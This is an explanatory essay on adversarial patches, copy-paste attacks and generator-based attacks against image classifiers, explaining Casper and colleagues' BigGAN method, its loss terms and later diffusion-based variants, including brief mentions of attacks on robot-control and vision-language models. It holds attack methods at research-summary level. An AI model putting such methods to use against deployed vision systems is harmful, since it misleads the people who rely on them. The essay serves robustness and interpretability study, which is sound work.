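# Copy-Paste Attacks and Feature-Level Adversarial Patches: What They Reveal About Learned Associations

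## Classifiers, adversarial patches and learned shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Feature-level adversarial patches and copy-paste attacks both make a classifier give a wrong answer by adding something to the picture that a person can see and name. A feature-level patch is made with an image-generating network, whose output is optimized to cause the error. A copy-paste attack uses an ordinary photograph. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the classifier's answer changed to "fly".

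Researchers in this line of work care about such errors mainly as evidence. When a nameable object fools a network, they want to know whether the error reveals something the network learned from its training pictures, and whether anyone would have guessed it by looking through those pictures. The error alone doesn't answer either question. A patch full of coloured circles might work because of the circles or because of some fine texture that no person notices. If the texture is responsible, it is wrong to conclude that coloured circles push the network towards "fly".

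### What a classifier computes

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, and an image classifier is a function that maps those numbers to a label. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

Most work on patches uses labels from ImageNet, a large collection of annotated photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard test. Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition held about 1.4 million pictures. No category contains another, so the list cannot include both "dog" and a breed of dog. Each picture has exactly one correct label, even if it shows a banana, a notebook and a mug on a table.

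An image classifier passes a picture through many layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. The last layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the next-to-last layer's activations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore treat the next-to-last layer's activations as the features the network uses. But a single activation need not be more meaningful than a mixture of several. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the pictures that most strongly activated one unit had about as much in common as the pictures that most strongly activated a random mixture of units.

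A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If class $c$ has score $z_c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Take three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 0. The first gets about 87%, the second 12%, the third under 2%. Now raise the second score from 2 to 5 and leave the others alone: the second class has 73% and the first has dropped to 27%, although its own score never moved. So an added object can push out the right answer without hiding anything.

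People usually call the resulting probability the classifier's confidence. It is a share of a fixed total, and the formula doesn't guarantee that answers given with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. In an attack, the source class is the picture's correct label, the target class is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the target confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the target class.

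### Adversarial examples, and why they are hard to read

Szegedy and colleagues used the term "adversarial example" for a picture that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a label they chose, and found one for every network and picture they tried. They took a random selection of photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had classified correctly, and made it label them "ostrich" with changes a viewer can hardly see.

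Random noise harms classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, and the classifier was still right about half the time. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. For example, an image might have 150,528 values, with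 an average weight magnitude of 0.01 (an invented figure) and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which was the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale of the network attacked in the paper. The score then rises by about 10.5, which softmax turns into a more than 30,000-fold increase in the odds of this class against any other whose score stayed the same, even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they behave enough like them locally for this explanation to apply, and a fast attack based on that guess fooled a wide range of models.

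The smallest experiment in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is the most instructive about what a network has learned. It used a model with no hidden layers, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation for such a model is known exactly and consists of the sign of each weight. This perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but when it was shown as an image, a person could not readily see what it had to do with 3s or 7s. If the best possible attack on one of the simplest models is this hard to interpret, there is little hope of interpreting one made for a deep network.

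Adversarial perturbations can carry information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues took a set of training pictures, picked a new class for each at random, added a tiny perturbation that made a standard network output that class, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this set did well on the unmodified test pictures, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that go with the classes in ordinary pictures too. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they help predict the label but can be reversed by a very small change to the picture.

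That account covers only some adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether an altered picture changed their outputs too. If it did, the perturbation had probably used a pattern in the data; otherwise, they counted it as a bug in one particular network. Weak attacks produced a sizeable share of bugs, while stronger ones mostly used predictive patterns. Under small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts, pictures from a standard attack kept the wrong label about 95% of the time, whereas pictures built not to fool the copies went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also complicates the account, arguing that many patterns which look meaningless in isolation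 are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

Pixel attacks can therefore show something about what a network learned, contrary to a common complaint, but a person can learn very little from looking at one. A small perturbation proves that the network can fail, but it looks like noise, and inspecting it will not settle whether it exploits a regularity of the data or an accident of one training run.

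Most of these results come from an earlier period of research. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and say that the field has moved on to language models, where its problems are harder even to define. Some work on small perturbations continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the type of image network that many of the patch experiments attack.

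### Patches made of pixels

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change to the picture be invisible. Their attack replaces a small region of the picture with anything the attacker chooses. They adjusted the patch's pixels step by step, each time testing it on different pictures and at different positions, sizes and angles so that it could not depend on any one scene, and then printed it as a sticker. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

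For comparison, Brown and colleagues also inserted a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the optimized patch, so the patch's effect is not simply that of adding a toaster to the scene. They suspected that the patch works because a network that must give one label to a picture of several objects has to learn which is most salient, and the patch is far more salient to it than any real object. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

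A targeted attack makes the classifier output a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack only has to cause some error. A universal patch works on any source image, and a class-universal patch works on any image of one source class, such as bees. A universal patch has to be much larger than a change tailored to one image. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one pixel out of 1,024 was enough to fool a network on most of a set of tiny pictures, but that attacker could choose a different change for each picture and accept any mistake.

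Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that some failures come from one confusing feature and others from a new combination of features. Class-universal patches, which are designed to work across images of one source class, can reveal both kinds. For example, a patch that makes a classifier label bees as flies may work partly because of the wings already in the picture, and the same patch could have no effect on a photograph of a sofa.

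A pixel-level patch is visible but can be hard to interpret. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made one that was meant to cause a classifier to label bees as flies, and it showed fine, busy patterns but no coherent object. To make the patch easier to interpret, they used an image generator to create it.

### Generators and their latents

A generator is a network that does roughly the reverse of what a classifier does, turning a list of numbers into an image. Many of the patches discussed here were made using BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The discriminator is trained to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator is trained to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.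 Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on ImageNet and also gave the generator a class label, so a user can request a goldfish and get a different one for each list of random numbers.

The input numbers are called the latent. The word also covers the activations inside the generator, from which its later layers build the image. BigGAN feeds the input numbers into several layers, a design meant to let them influence both coarse structure and fine detail. Changing a latent, unlike changing a single pixel, alters many pixels together, often so that the result still looks like a picture of something. Attacks that adjust latents are therefore called feature-level.

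However, some of what appears in a patch could come from the generator rather than the classifier. Brock and colleagues found that some of their larger models produced visibly damaged images when they drew the latents (the generator's input numbers) from a narrower range than in training. An attacker who adjusts the latents to make the classifier fail may also move them outside the range in which the generator works well.

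### Associations and shortcuts

Suppose that, in a collection of photographs of violins and trumpets, a music stand happens to appear next to every violin and never next to a trumpet. A network trained on this collection can score perfectly on it by detecting music stands. If it learns to do this, it has a feature-class association, meaning that the presence of a music stand raises the probability it assigns to "violin". The association is also a shortcut, because a music stand is not part of what makes something a violin.

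*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real-world use. The usual test cannot find them because it uses pictures held out from the same collection as the training set. If a classifier has learned to recognize violins by the music stands next to them, it will do well on the held-out pictures, which also show the stands. Finding the shortcut requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, such as violins on a beach.

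Geirhos and colleagues describe real cases of learned shortcuts. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail to recognise them in unusual places. One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, and it used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

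A learned association is not necessarily a fault. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used their patches to find that a network connected barber-pole stripes with the class "barbershop", which they count as desirable because people look for the same stripes. The same network connected "bikini" with a particular type of skin, which they count as harmful. In the 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues mention that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food classes. Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, since a fork is fair evidence of a dish but does not define one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". An attack can at most show that an association exists, and people must decide whether it is bad.

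### The copy-paste attack

A copy-paste attack inserts a natural patch (all or part of an unmodified photograph) into another natural image so that the classifier makes an error people would not expect. The attacker chooses the photograph and where to put it.

The second condition separates a copy-paste attack from an optimized patch. A patch covering a sixteenth of a 224-by-224 picture has 9,408 adjustable numbers, which an optimizer can use to encode many patterns that people don't notice. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues raise the possibility that their own patches work through such hidden motifs and not through the features a person sees. A photograph of a traffic light was not optimized, so if it causes the same error as the patch that suggested it, the traffic light becomes a much better candidate for the cause.

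It is still only a candidate, because photographs have textures too, and an attacker who tries thousands of them and keeps the best one has some of the optimizer's freedom to exploit those textures. In the invented example, one would paste a music stand into a picture of a trumpet and see whether the classifier's answer changes to "violin". One would then replace the music stand with a chair of the same size in the same spot. If the chair works just as well, the music stand had little to do with the change.

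## Optimizing a patch inside an image generator

To make a copy-paste attack, someone has to choose what to paste, and few people would guess that adding a traffic light to a picture of a bee can make a classifier label the bee as a fly. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues got the idea from patches they had optimized inside the image generator BigGAN. They wanted patches that a person could describe and that worked in many different pictures, because a patch that works in only one picture is a poor basis for any general claim about the classifier.

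### One step of the search

The attacker chooses a target class, such as "fly", and uses BigGAN to generate an initial picture for the patch. BigGAN builds a picture in stages, each passing a large array of activations to the next. The attack adds a perturbation to the activations from one stage, and the remaining stages turn the altered activations into a slightly different picture. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues found that the attack improved when they also slightly perturbed the generator's input.

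A program then randomly shifts the patch's colours, blurs it, adds noise, rotates it and tilts it in perspective. It pastes the result at a random place in a random source image and runs the classifier on the whole picture. From the classifier's output it computes a loss, a number that falls as the target confidence rises. Every operation is differentiable, so the program can compute the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each number in the perturbation went up slightly. The program changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts again with new source images, positions and distortions.

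The search changes only the perturbation, while the weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed. The attacker still needs to know the classifier's weights to compute the gradient, which makes this a "white-box" attack.

In one short search from their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues optimized a 64-by-64-pixel patch over 64 batches of 32 insertions, or 2,048 patched pictures in all.

### The loss as an equation

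Casper, Nadeau and colleagues define the search by an equation. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l} \Big[ -\log C_y\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) + R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) \Big] \qquad (1)$$

- $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\min$ asks for the $\delta$ that makes the rest of the expression as small as possible.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws of a source image $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{X}$, a distortion $t$ from a set $\mathcal{T}$ and an insertion place $l$ from a set $\mathcal{L}$.
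- $A(x,\delta,t,l)$ is the finished picture, with the patch drawn, distorted and pasted in.
- $C_y$ is the probability that the attacked classifier $C$ gives to the target class $y$, in other words the target confidence.
- $-\log C_y$, with the natural logarithm, is the cross-entropy loss.
- $R$ is a penalty on the appearance of the result.

The cross-entropy loss is about 6.0 at a target confidence of 0.0024, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.03 at 0.97. The logarithm helps most at the start, when the confidence $p$ is close to zero. If the attacker tried to raise $p$ directly, its slope with respect to the target class's score would be $p(1-p)$, or about 0.002 when $p$ is 0.0024, and the search would hardly progress. The slope of $-\log p$ at the same confidence is $-(1-p)$, which is almost $-1$.

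The choice of $\mathcal{X}$ determines what we can conclude from a successful patch. Optimizing over images of every class produces a universal patch, while optimizing over images of bees alone produces a class-universal one. As with the toaster sticker, randomly varying the scenes, positions and distortions keeps the patch from depending on any one picture.

In the basic patch attack, $R$ contains only the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is higher for speckled noise than for smooth areas.

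### Patches, regions and channels

The activations inside the generator form a block whose height and width correspond roughly to positions in the picture. Its depth consists of channels, and each channel responds to a different kind of pattern at every position. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used this layout to try several ways of adding a feature.

A patch attack pastes the generator's entire output into a photograph as a small square that covers a sixteenth of the image.

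A region attack starts from a full image produced by the generator. The attacker replaces a square column of the block of activations, through all of its channels, with optimized numbers. The column takes up an eighth of the block and stays in the same position throughout the search. The generator's later stages render the new numbers together with their surroundings, so the added feature can blend into the scene.

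To make a generalized patch, the attacker takes a finished region attack, measures how much each pixel differs from the original picture, smooths these differences, and keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most. The resulting cut-out can have any shape and can be placed anywhere in another image. For both region and generalized-patch attacks, the search used milder distortions (blurring and mirroring) and an extra penalty on the perceptual difference from the original picture.

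A channel attack changes a quarter of the channels at every position, much as one might edit only the red values of a photograph, and it alters the texture of the whole picture. Channel attacks on a single picture were very easy, but universal ones were difficult, so the team made class-universal ones instead and showed the best 5 of 16.

Square patches generally worked best. Square and generalized patches also give better evidence about how a classifier treats real photographs, because the image around the patch can be a real photograph. A successful region or channel attack shows that the classifier mislabels an image that BigGAN generated entirely.

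### Keeping the patch from looking like its target

Nothing in equation 1 prevents a patch for "fly" from turning into a picture of a fly, which would show only that the classifier recognises flies. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues therefore added terms that favour a disguised patch, one that resembles something other than the target class. They didn't mainly want to fool people. They wanted people to learn which realistic features might cause a mistake. The full penalty is

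$$R(a) = \lambda_1\, TV(a) + \lambda_2\, F(b) + \lambda_3\, H(b) + \lambda_4 \log C'_y(b) \qquad (2)$$

Here $a$ is the attacked picture, $b$ is the patch cut out of it and resized, and $C'$ is an auxiliary classifier. The four $\lambda$ values are weights that the experimenter sets.

$TV$ is again the total variation. $F$ is large when BigGAN's discriminator rates the patch as fake, so lowering it should make the patch look more realistic. $H$ is the entropy of the auxiliary classifier's output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally, so a low entropy means the patch looks like one particular thing, though the experimenter doesn't choose which. The last term contains the logarithm of the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to the target class. The term falls as that probability falls, so minimizing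 it favors patches that don't resemble the target.

For $C'$ the team used two ResNet50 networks that had already gone through training on adversarial examples, since patches came out easier to interpret with them. (Why such networks help is a question for the account of readability that follows.)

The two equations are in tension. The attacked classifier must output "fly" when the patch is small, distorted and surrounded by a scene, while the auxiliary classifier must not classify the same patch as a fly when it is alone and enlarged. A patch can meet both conditions because the inputs differ in size and context, and often because the networks differ too. But a patch can then satisfy the equations just because classifiers respond differently to it at different sizes. One patch that looks like a crane at full size may work because its colouring resembles a pufferfish's, which is relevant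 to the question of generator artifacts.

### What each part contributes

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, to find out which parts matter.

| Condition | Generator | Discriminator term | Entropy term | Target-class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No generator | no | yes | yes | yes |
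| No discriminator term | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No entropy term | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No target-class penalty | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generator only | yes | no | no | no |
| Pixels only | no | no | no | no |

All seven conditions kept the random distortions and the total-variation penalty, and started from a BigGAN-generated image. The pixels-only condition is otherwise the same as Brown and colleagues' attack, which produced the toaster sticker.

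For each condition, the team made universal patches for randomly chosen target classes until 250 of them counted as disguised. A patch counted as disguised if the ResNet50, shown the patch alone, did not classify it as the target class. For each patch, they then averaged the network's confidence in the target class over 100 source images.

The pixels-only patches had the lowest target confidence and the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. An attacker who controls every pixel could in principle draw anything that BigGAN can, so the generator's advantage must be that it makes good patches easier to find. The comparison kept the rest of the training the same, so a longer or differently tuned pixel search might narrow the gap.

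No version was best at both attack strength and disguise. Some were worse than others on both, and the rest involved a tradeoff between the two, which the experimenter can adjust with the $\lambda$ weights. Confidence also varied a great deal within each condition, largely because some target classes are much easier to reach.

The disguise test is weak because it uses the attacked network to judge the patch, so a patch can pass and still look like nothing in particular. As a rough stand-in for human judgement, the team measured how confidently another classifier, Inception-v3, labelled each patch. The full method and the version without the discriminator term did best. The discriminator therefore made little difference on this measure, though one might expect it to contribute most to realism. The 2023 recipe left out both the discriminator and the auxiliary classifiers. In the team's own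 subjective judgement, the full method produced the best-disguised patches.

As a baseline, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class. The mean target confidence was 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they used crops from the middle of such photographs. Confidence split evenly over 1,000 classes would be 0.001 for each, so a small photograph of the right object had little effect on the classifier. This comparison makes the optimized patches look impressive as attacks but harder to trust as evidence of learned associations. A patch that works so much better than a real photograph of the target may contain something that no photograph has.

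### On paper and on another network

A printed patch has to keep working after it is printed and photographed in real lighting. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made another 100 disguised universal patches, printed the 10 with the highest target confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean target confidence was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318). Printing thus reduced the patches' average effect by less than half.

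The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the results must have been very uneven, and the value for a typical photograph may have been far from 0.312. The 90 values also aren't independent, since each patch appears nine times and each object ten times. And these were the best 10 patches out of 100. The experiment shows that some patches still work after being printed, so they don't all depend on exact pixel values, but it doesn't show how often a patch would still work.

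Transfer to another network is the more interesting test of where an association comes from. As in Crawford and colleagues' test with retrained copies, a patch that also fools a network it wasn't optimized against probably uses something the networks share. The team optimized patches against seven classifiers at once and tried them on a separate ResNet50. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" reached a mean target confidence above 0.1. The team showed the best 5 out of 64.

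That is about forty times the baseline for pasted photographs, but still too low to change the answer in most pictures. The test was also easier than it sounds, because two of the seven classifiers were themselves ResNet50s, though adversarially trained.

### Many patches from one generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues report that when a patch has to work in any picture, survive distortion and hide its target, the attack is generally weaker, the search takes longer, and the experimenter has to screen more patches to find good ones. Computing time was not the main problem, since the whole project took under 400 hours, mostly on graphics cards that were already old. The examples they show were heavily selected, so they illustrate what the method can find but give little indication of how often it finds it.

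The team thought the time needed to make patches could become a bottleneck for adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images with the correct labels. In their own small trial on five pairs of similar classes, such as alligators and crocodiles, this training raised accuracy at telling the two apart by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 points for patch attacks. Doing the same for 1,000 classes would require making patches much faster.

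The original method searches for one perturbation of the generator's latents and produces one patch. In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant that instead fine-tunes the generator, adjusting its weights until the patches it produces from random inputs tend to cause the error. This gives a distribution of patches. Each new patch takes a single pass through the generator, so an experimenter can draw many and keep the best. The patches also look different from those of the original method, which is useful when looking for a common theme.

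A later version comes from a contest in which teams tried to identify the triggers the organizers had planted in a classifier. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry by Yun's team that fine-tuned BigGAN and brought back a penalty for resembling the target class. The team selected patches from several training runs and also looked for classes that the tampered network confused more than a clean network did. This entry set the record on the benchmark. However, someone looking for the natural mistakes of an ordinary classifier can't make the same comparison, because there is no clean copy.

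### Diffusion models and newer classifiers

The original team expected the generator's quality to ultimately limit the method, and generators have improved a lot since BigGAN. Most newer attacks use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture appears. In a latent diffusion model, this happens in a compressed array of numbers, which a decoder then turns into pixels. An attacker can adjust the starting noise, the array at any step, or the text prompt.

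Several groups have used that freedom to attack systems other than classifiers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities (2026)*, a survey, lists patches against object detectors, some of which are made by perturbing the latent and simulating the effects of printing. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations (2026)* describes pixel patches against face recognition whose harsh texture made them hard to print. Its solution is to train a network whose output is added to the latent of a pretrained diffusion model before decoding. *Hidden in Plain Sight (2026)* attacks models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The attack starts from a harmless picture and alters its latent during denoising to make the robot take an action the attacker chose, while keeping the latent loosely tied to the original picture's latent.

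A better generator doesn't guarantee an interpretable attack. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) note that simply adding a classifier's gradient to the denoising process often produces almost the same picture as denoising without the attack. The result is a conventional invisible perturbation. The changes are also hard to see in *You Only Look One Step (2025)*, which offers a more efficient way to compute gradients through the many denoising steps and tests it by attacking a ResNet50. Its illustrations magnify the difference between the clean and attacked images five times. *Latent Transfer Attack (2026)* skips the denoising and directly optimizes the latent of a diffusion model's autoencoder. This favours smooth changes over fine noise, but a smooth change may not be a feature that anyone can name.

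Collins and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways. They averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the fine perturbations. They also steered the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, towards a prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger". The method makes whole images, not patches. When a ResNet50 supplied the gradients and the targets were chosen at random, 96.9% of the images fooled that network, 49.0% fooled Swin-B and 36.8% fooled ViT-H. The last two are vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of tiles. A standard pixel attack fooled the ResNet50 99.4% of the time but had almost no effect on the other two. Swin-B got 5.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 4.5% of unaltered photographs, and ViT-H got 10.5% wrong, compared with 10.9%.

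This is much stronger transfer than the BigGAN patches achieved, though the measures differ because Collins and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. It is less clear what the transfer reveals, because the prompt names the target class. If a burger picture contains something banana-like, the diffusion model may have put it there without any influence from the classifier. In that case the image is not disguised in the sense of equation 2, and "banana" may not be much of a mistake. Each image took about 103 seconds to generate on a modern graphics card.

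Disguise matters even less in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which attacks vision transformers as well as older networks. A generator redraws a seed picture as a patch, and the loss keeps the patch close to the seed. The attack places the patch where a heatmap from a separate ResNet-50 peaks for the target class. On Swin-B, patches of 32 by 32 pixels succeeded 99.3% of the time with this placement and 6.7% with random placement. Random placement was much weaker in most of the tests, so these patches rely on position in a way that equation 1 was meant to exclude.

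Kazoom and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the training loss includes the attacked model's confidence in the target class, and following the gradient of that loss would ordinarily require access to the model. They also report as a success that a classifier labels nearly all of the larger patches as the target class when they are shown alone. If such a patch still looks like its seed to a person, then the features that cause the classification are again invisible to people, which helps an attacker but doesn't help diagnose the model.

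The successor closest to the original purpose is Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), *DASH*, which looks for pictures that make a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images, report an object that isn't there. They optimize the conditioning $C$, the encoded prompt that guides the diffusion model to an image $q(C)$:

$$\min_{C}\; -\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{OBJ} \mid q(C))\big)$$

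The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether it can see the object. The second rises if a separate object detector finds the object in the picture, so it serves the same purpose as the target-class penalty in equation 2. The detector is more reliable for this check than the attacked network because it was built to locate objects and doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes. Augustin and colleagues also use a diffusion model that needs only one denoising step, which avoids most of the computation required to calculate gradients through a long chain of steps. The program uses the generated pictures only as queries to search for real photographs that cause the same false "Yes".

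## Why these patches are easier to read than pixel noise

Searches over pixels and over a generator's latents both follow gradients that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class, but the latent search is much more likely to produce something a person can name. This is partly because random distortions weaken fine patterns and the generator steers the search towards images that resemble photographs. Neither changes the classifier, so it may still respond to meaningless texture even when the patch is readable.

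The problem also arises outside attacks. Researchers who want to know what a unit in a network responds to often start from random pixels and adjust them until the unit responds strongly, a method called activation maximization or feature visualization. A survey chapter by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) includes an image optimized this way, with no other constraint, for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. They label the result a "rubbish example".

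*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces part of this noise to the networks' structure. Many layers shrink the grid of activations, either by applying a filter only at every second position (a strided convolution) or by merging neighbouring values (pooling). Some pixels then affect more of the remaining positions than their neighbours do. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which an optimizer following that gradient reproduces in the image. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the rest, but they think it is closely related to adversarial examples.

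### Random distortions weaken fine patterns

The toaster sticker owes its random positions, sizes and angles to a method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They wanted adversarial objects that would work in the physical world, where ordinary adversarial pictures often fail after a small change of viewpoint. Their search maximizes an average over a chosen distribution $T$ of transformations:

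$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the target class. The distance $d$ measures how different the two pictures look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. The loss for feature-level patches uses the same kind of average but also averages over random scenes.

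A simple calculation shows why the average works against fine patterns. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that the target class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, which is not true of a deep network. Suppose the attacker adds smooth stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels and line up perfectly with stripes in the weights. If the patch then moves by $s$ pixels across the stripes, their contribution to the score changes by a factor of $\cos(2\pi s/P)$. For random shifts that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, the average factor is

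$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi s/P)\big] = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, the stripes keep the following share of their effect:

| Period of the pattern | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 29% |
| 16 pixels | 73% |
| 32 pixels | 93% |

Shifting a striped pattern that repeats every 4 pixels by two pixels swaps its light and dark stripes, so the pattern lowers the score it was meant to raise. The same shift moves a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels by only a sixteenth of its period. An optimizer that can change the patch only a little at each step will therefore use those changes to build the coarse pattern.

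Blurring has a similar effect and doesn't need the linear assumption. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels reduces the contrast of stripes by exactly the factor in the equation, regardless of the classifier. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues included such a blur among their distortions. Olah and colleagues note that blurring and penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels discourage legitimate edges along with the noise.

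The shift calculation overstates how much random placement weakens fine patterns in real networks. If it held for them, pasting a patch at random places across a picture would cancel the 32-pixel stripes too, since the shifts would be far larger than two pixels. But a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it can respond to a fine texture wherever it appears. Random placement therefore removes patterns that work only at exact positions, but not a texture that the network detects anywhere, provided the texture also survives the blurring and resizing.

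Athalye and colleagues confirmed that an attack can be robust without being readable. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each for a random target class, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, resizing, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the target class to 96.4% of the transformed copies, yet many of the alterations were imperceptible. They also printed a plastic turtle with an optimized surface, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, although people could still clearly see a turtle. When the label wasn't "rifle", it was often "revolver" or "holster". The surface must have contained features that the network associates with guns in general, but people couldn't have identified them by looking at the turtle.

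Part of the difference comes from the distance term in Athalye and colleagues' loss, which is meant to keep alterations small. A basic patch search has no such term. They also found that handling a wider range of transformations generally required a larger alteration, which tends to make an attack more visible, though a large, visible pattern can still be meaningless.

The best evidence comes from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, who compared versions of their attack. Their pixel-only patches used the same distortions, total-variation penalty and BigGAN starting picture as the other versions, and some kept a "veneer-like resemblance" to that picture. Even so, the team saw finer patterns and less coherent objects in them than in the patches from the latent search. The team judged this by eye, knowing which patches were which, but the result suggests that distortions alone are not enough to make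 a patch easy to read. Collins and colleagues found with their diffusion model that a good generator alone is not enough either.

### The generator filters the gradient

In 2016, five years before the BigGAN patches, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a generator to activation maximization in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. The generator could reconstruct ImageNet pictures from the activations of one CaffeNet layer. To find out what a unit responds to, they optimized the generator's input until its output strongly activated the unit, keeping the weights of both networks fixed. The images showed recognisable candles and lawn mowers, where earlier methods had produced repeated fragments or noise.

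Their method passes the gradient back from the unit to the picture and then from the picture to the latent. The second step explains most of the gain in readability. Let $x = G(z)$ be the picture that the generator makes from the latent $z$, and let $f(x)$ be the quantity to raise, such as the logarithm of the target confidence. The Jacobian $J$ is a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent number, and each entry gives the rate at which that pixel value changes as that latent number goes up. By the chain rule,

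$$\nabla_z f = J^{\top}\, \nabla_x f$$

An ordinary pixel attack follows the pixel gradient $\nabla_x f$, including its noise. Multiplying this gradient by $J^{\top}$ takes its dot product with each image change that the latent can make. Any part of the gradient at right angles to all of those changes becomes zero in this multiplication, so it doesn't affect the search.

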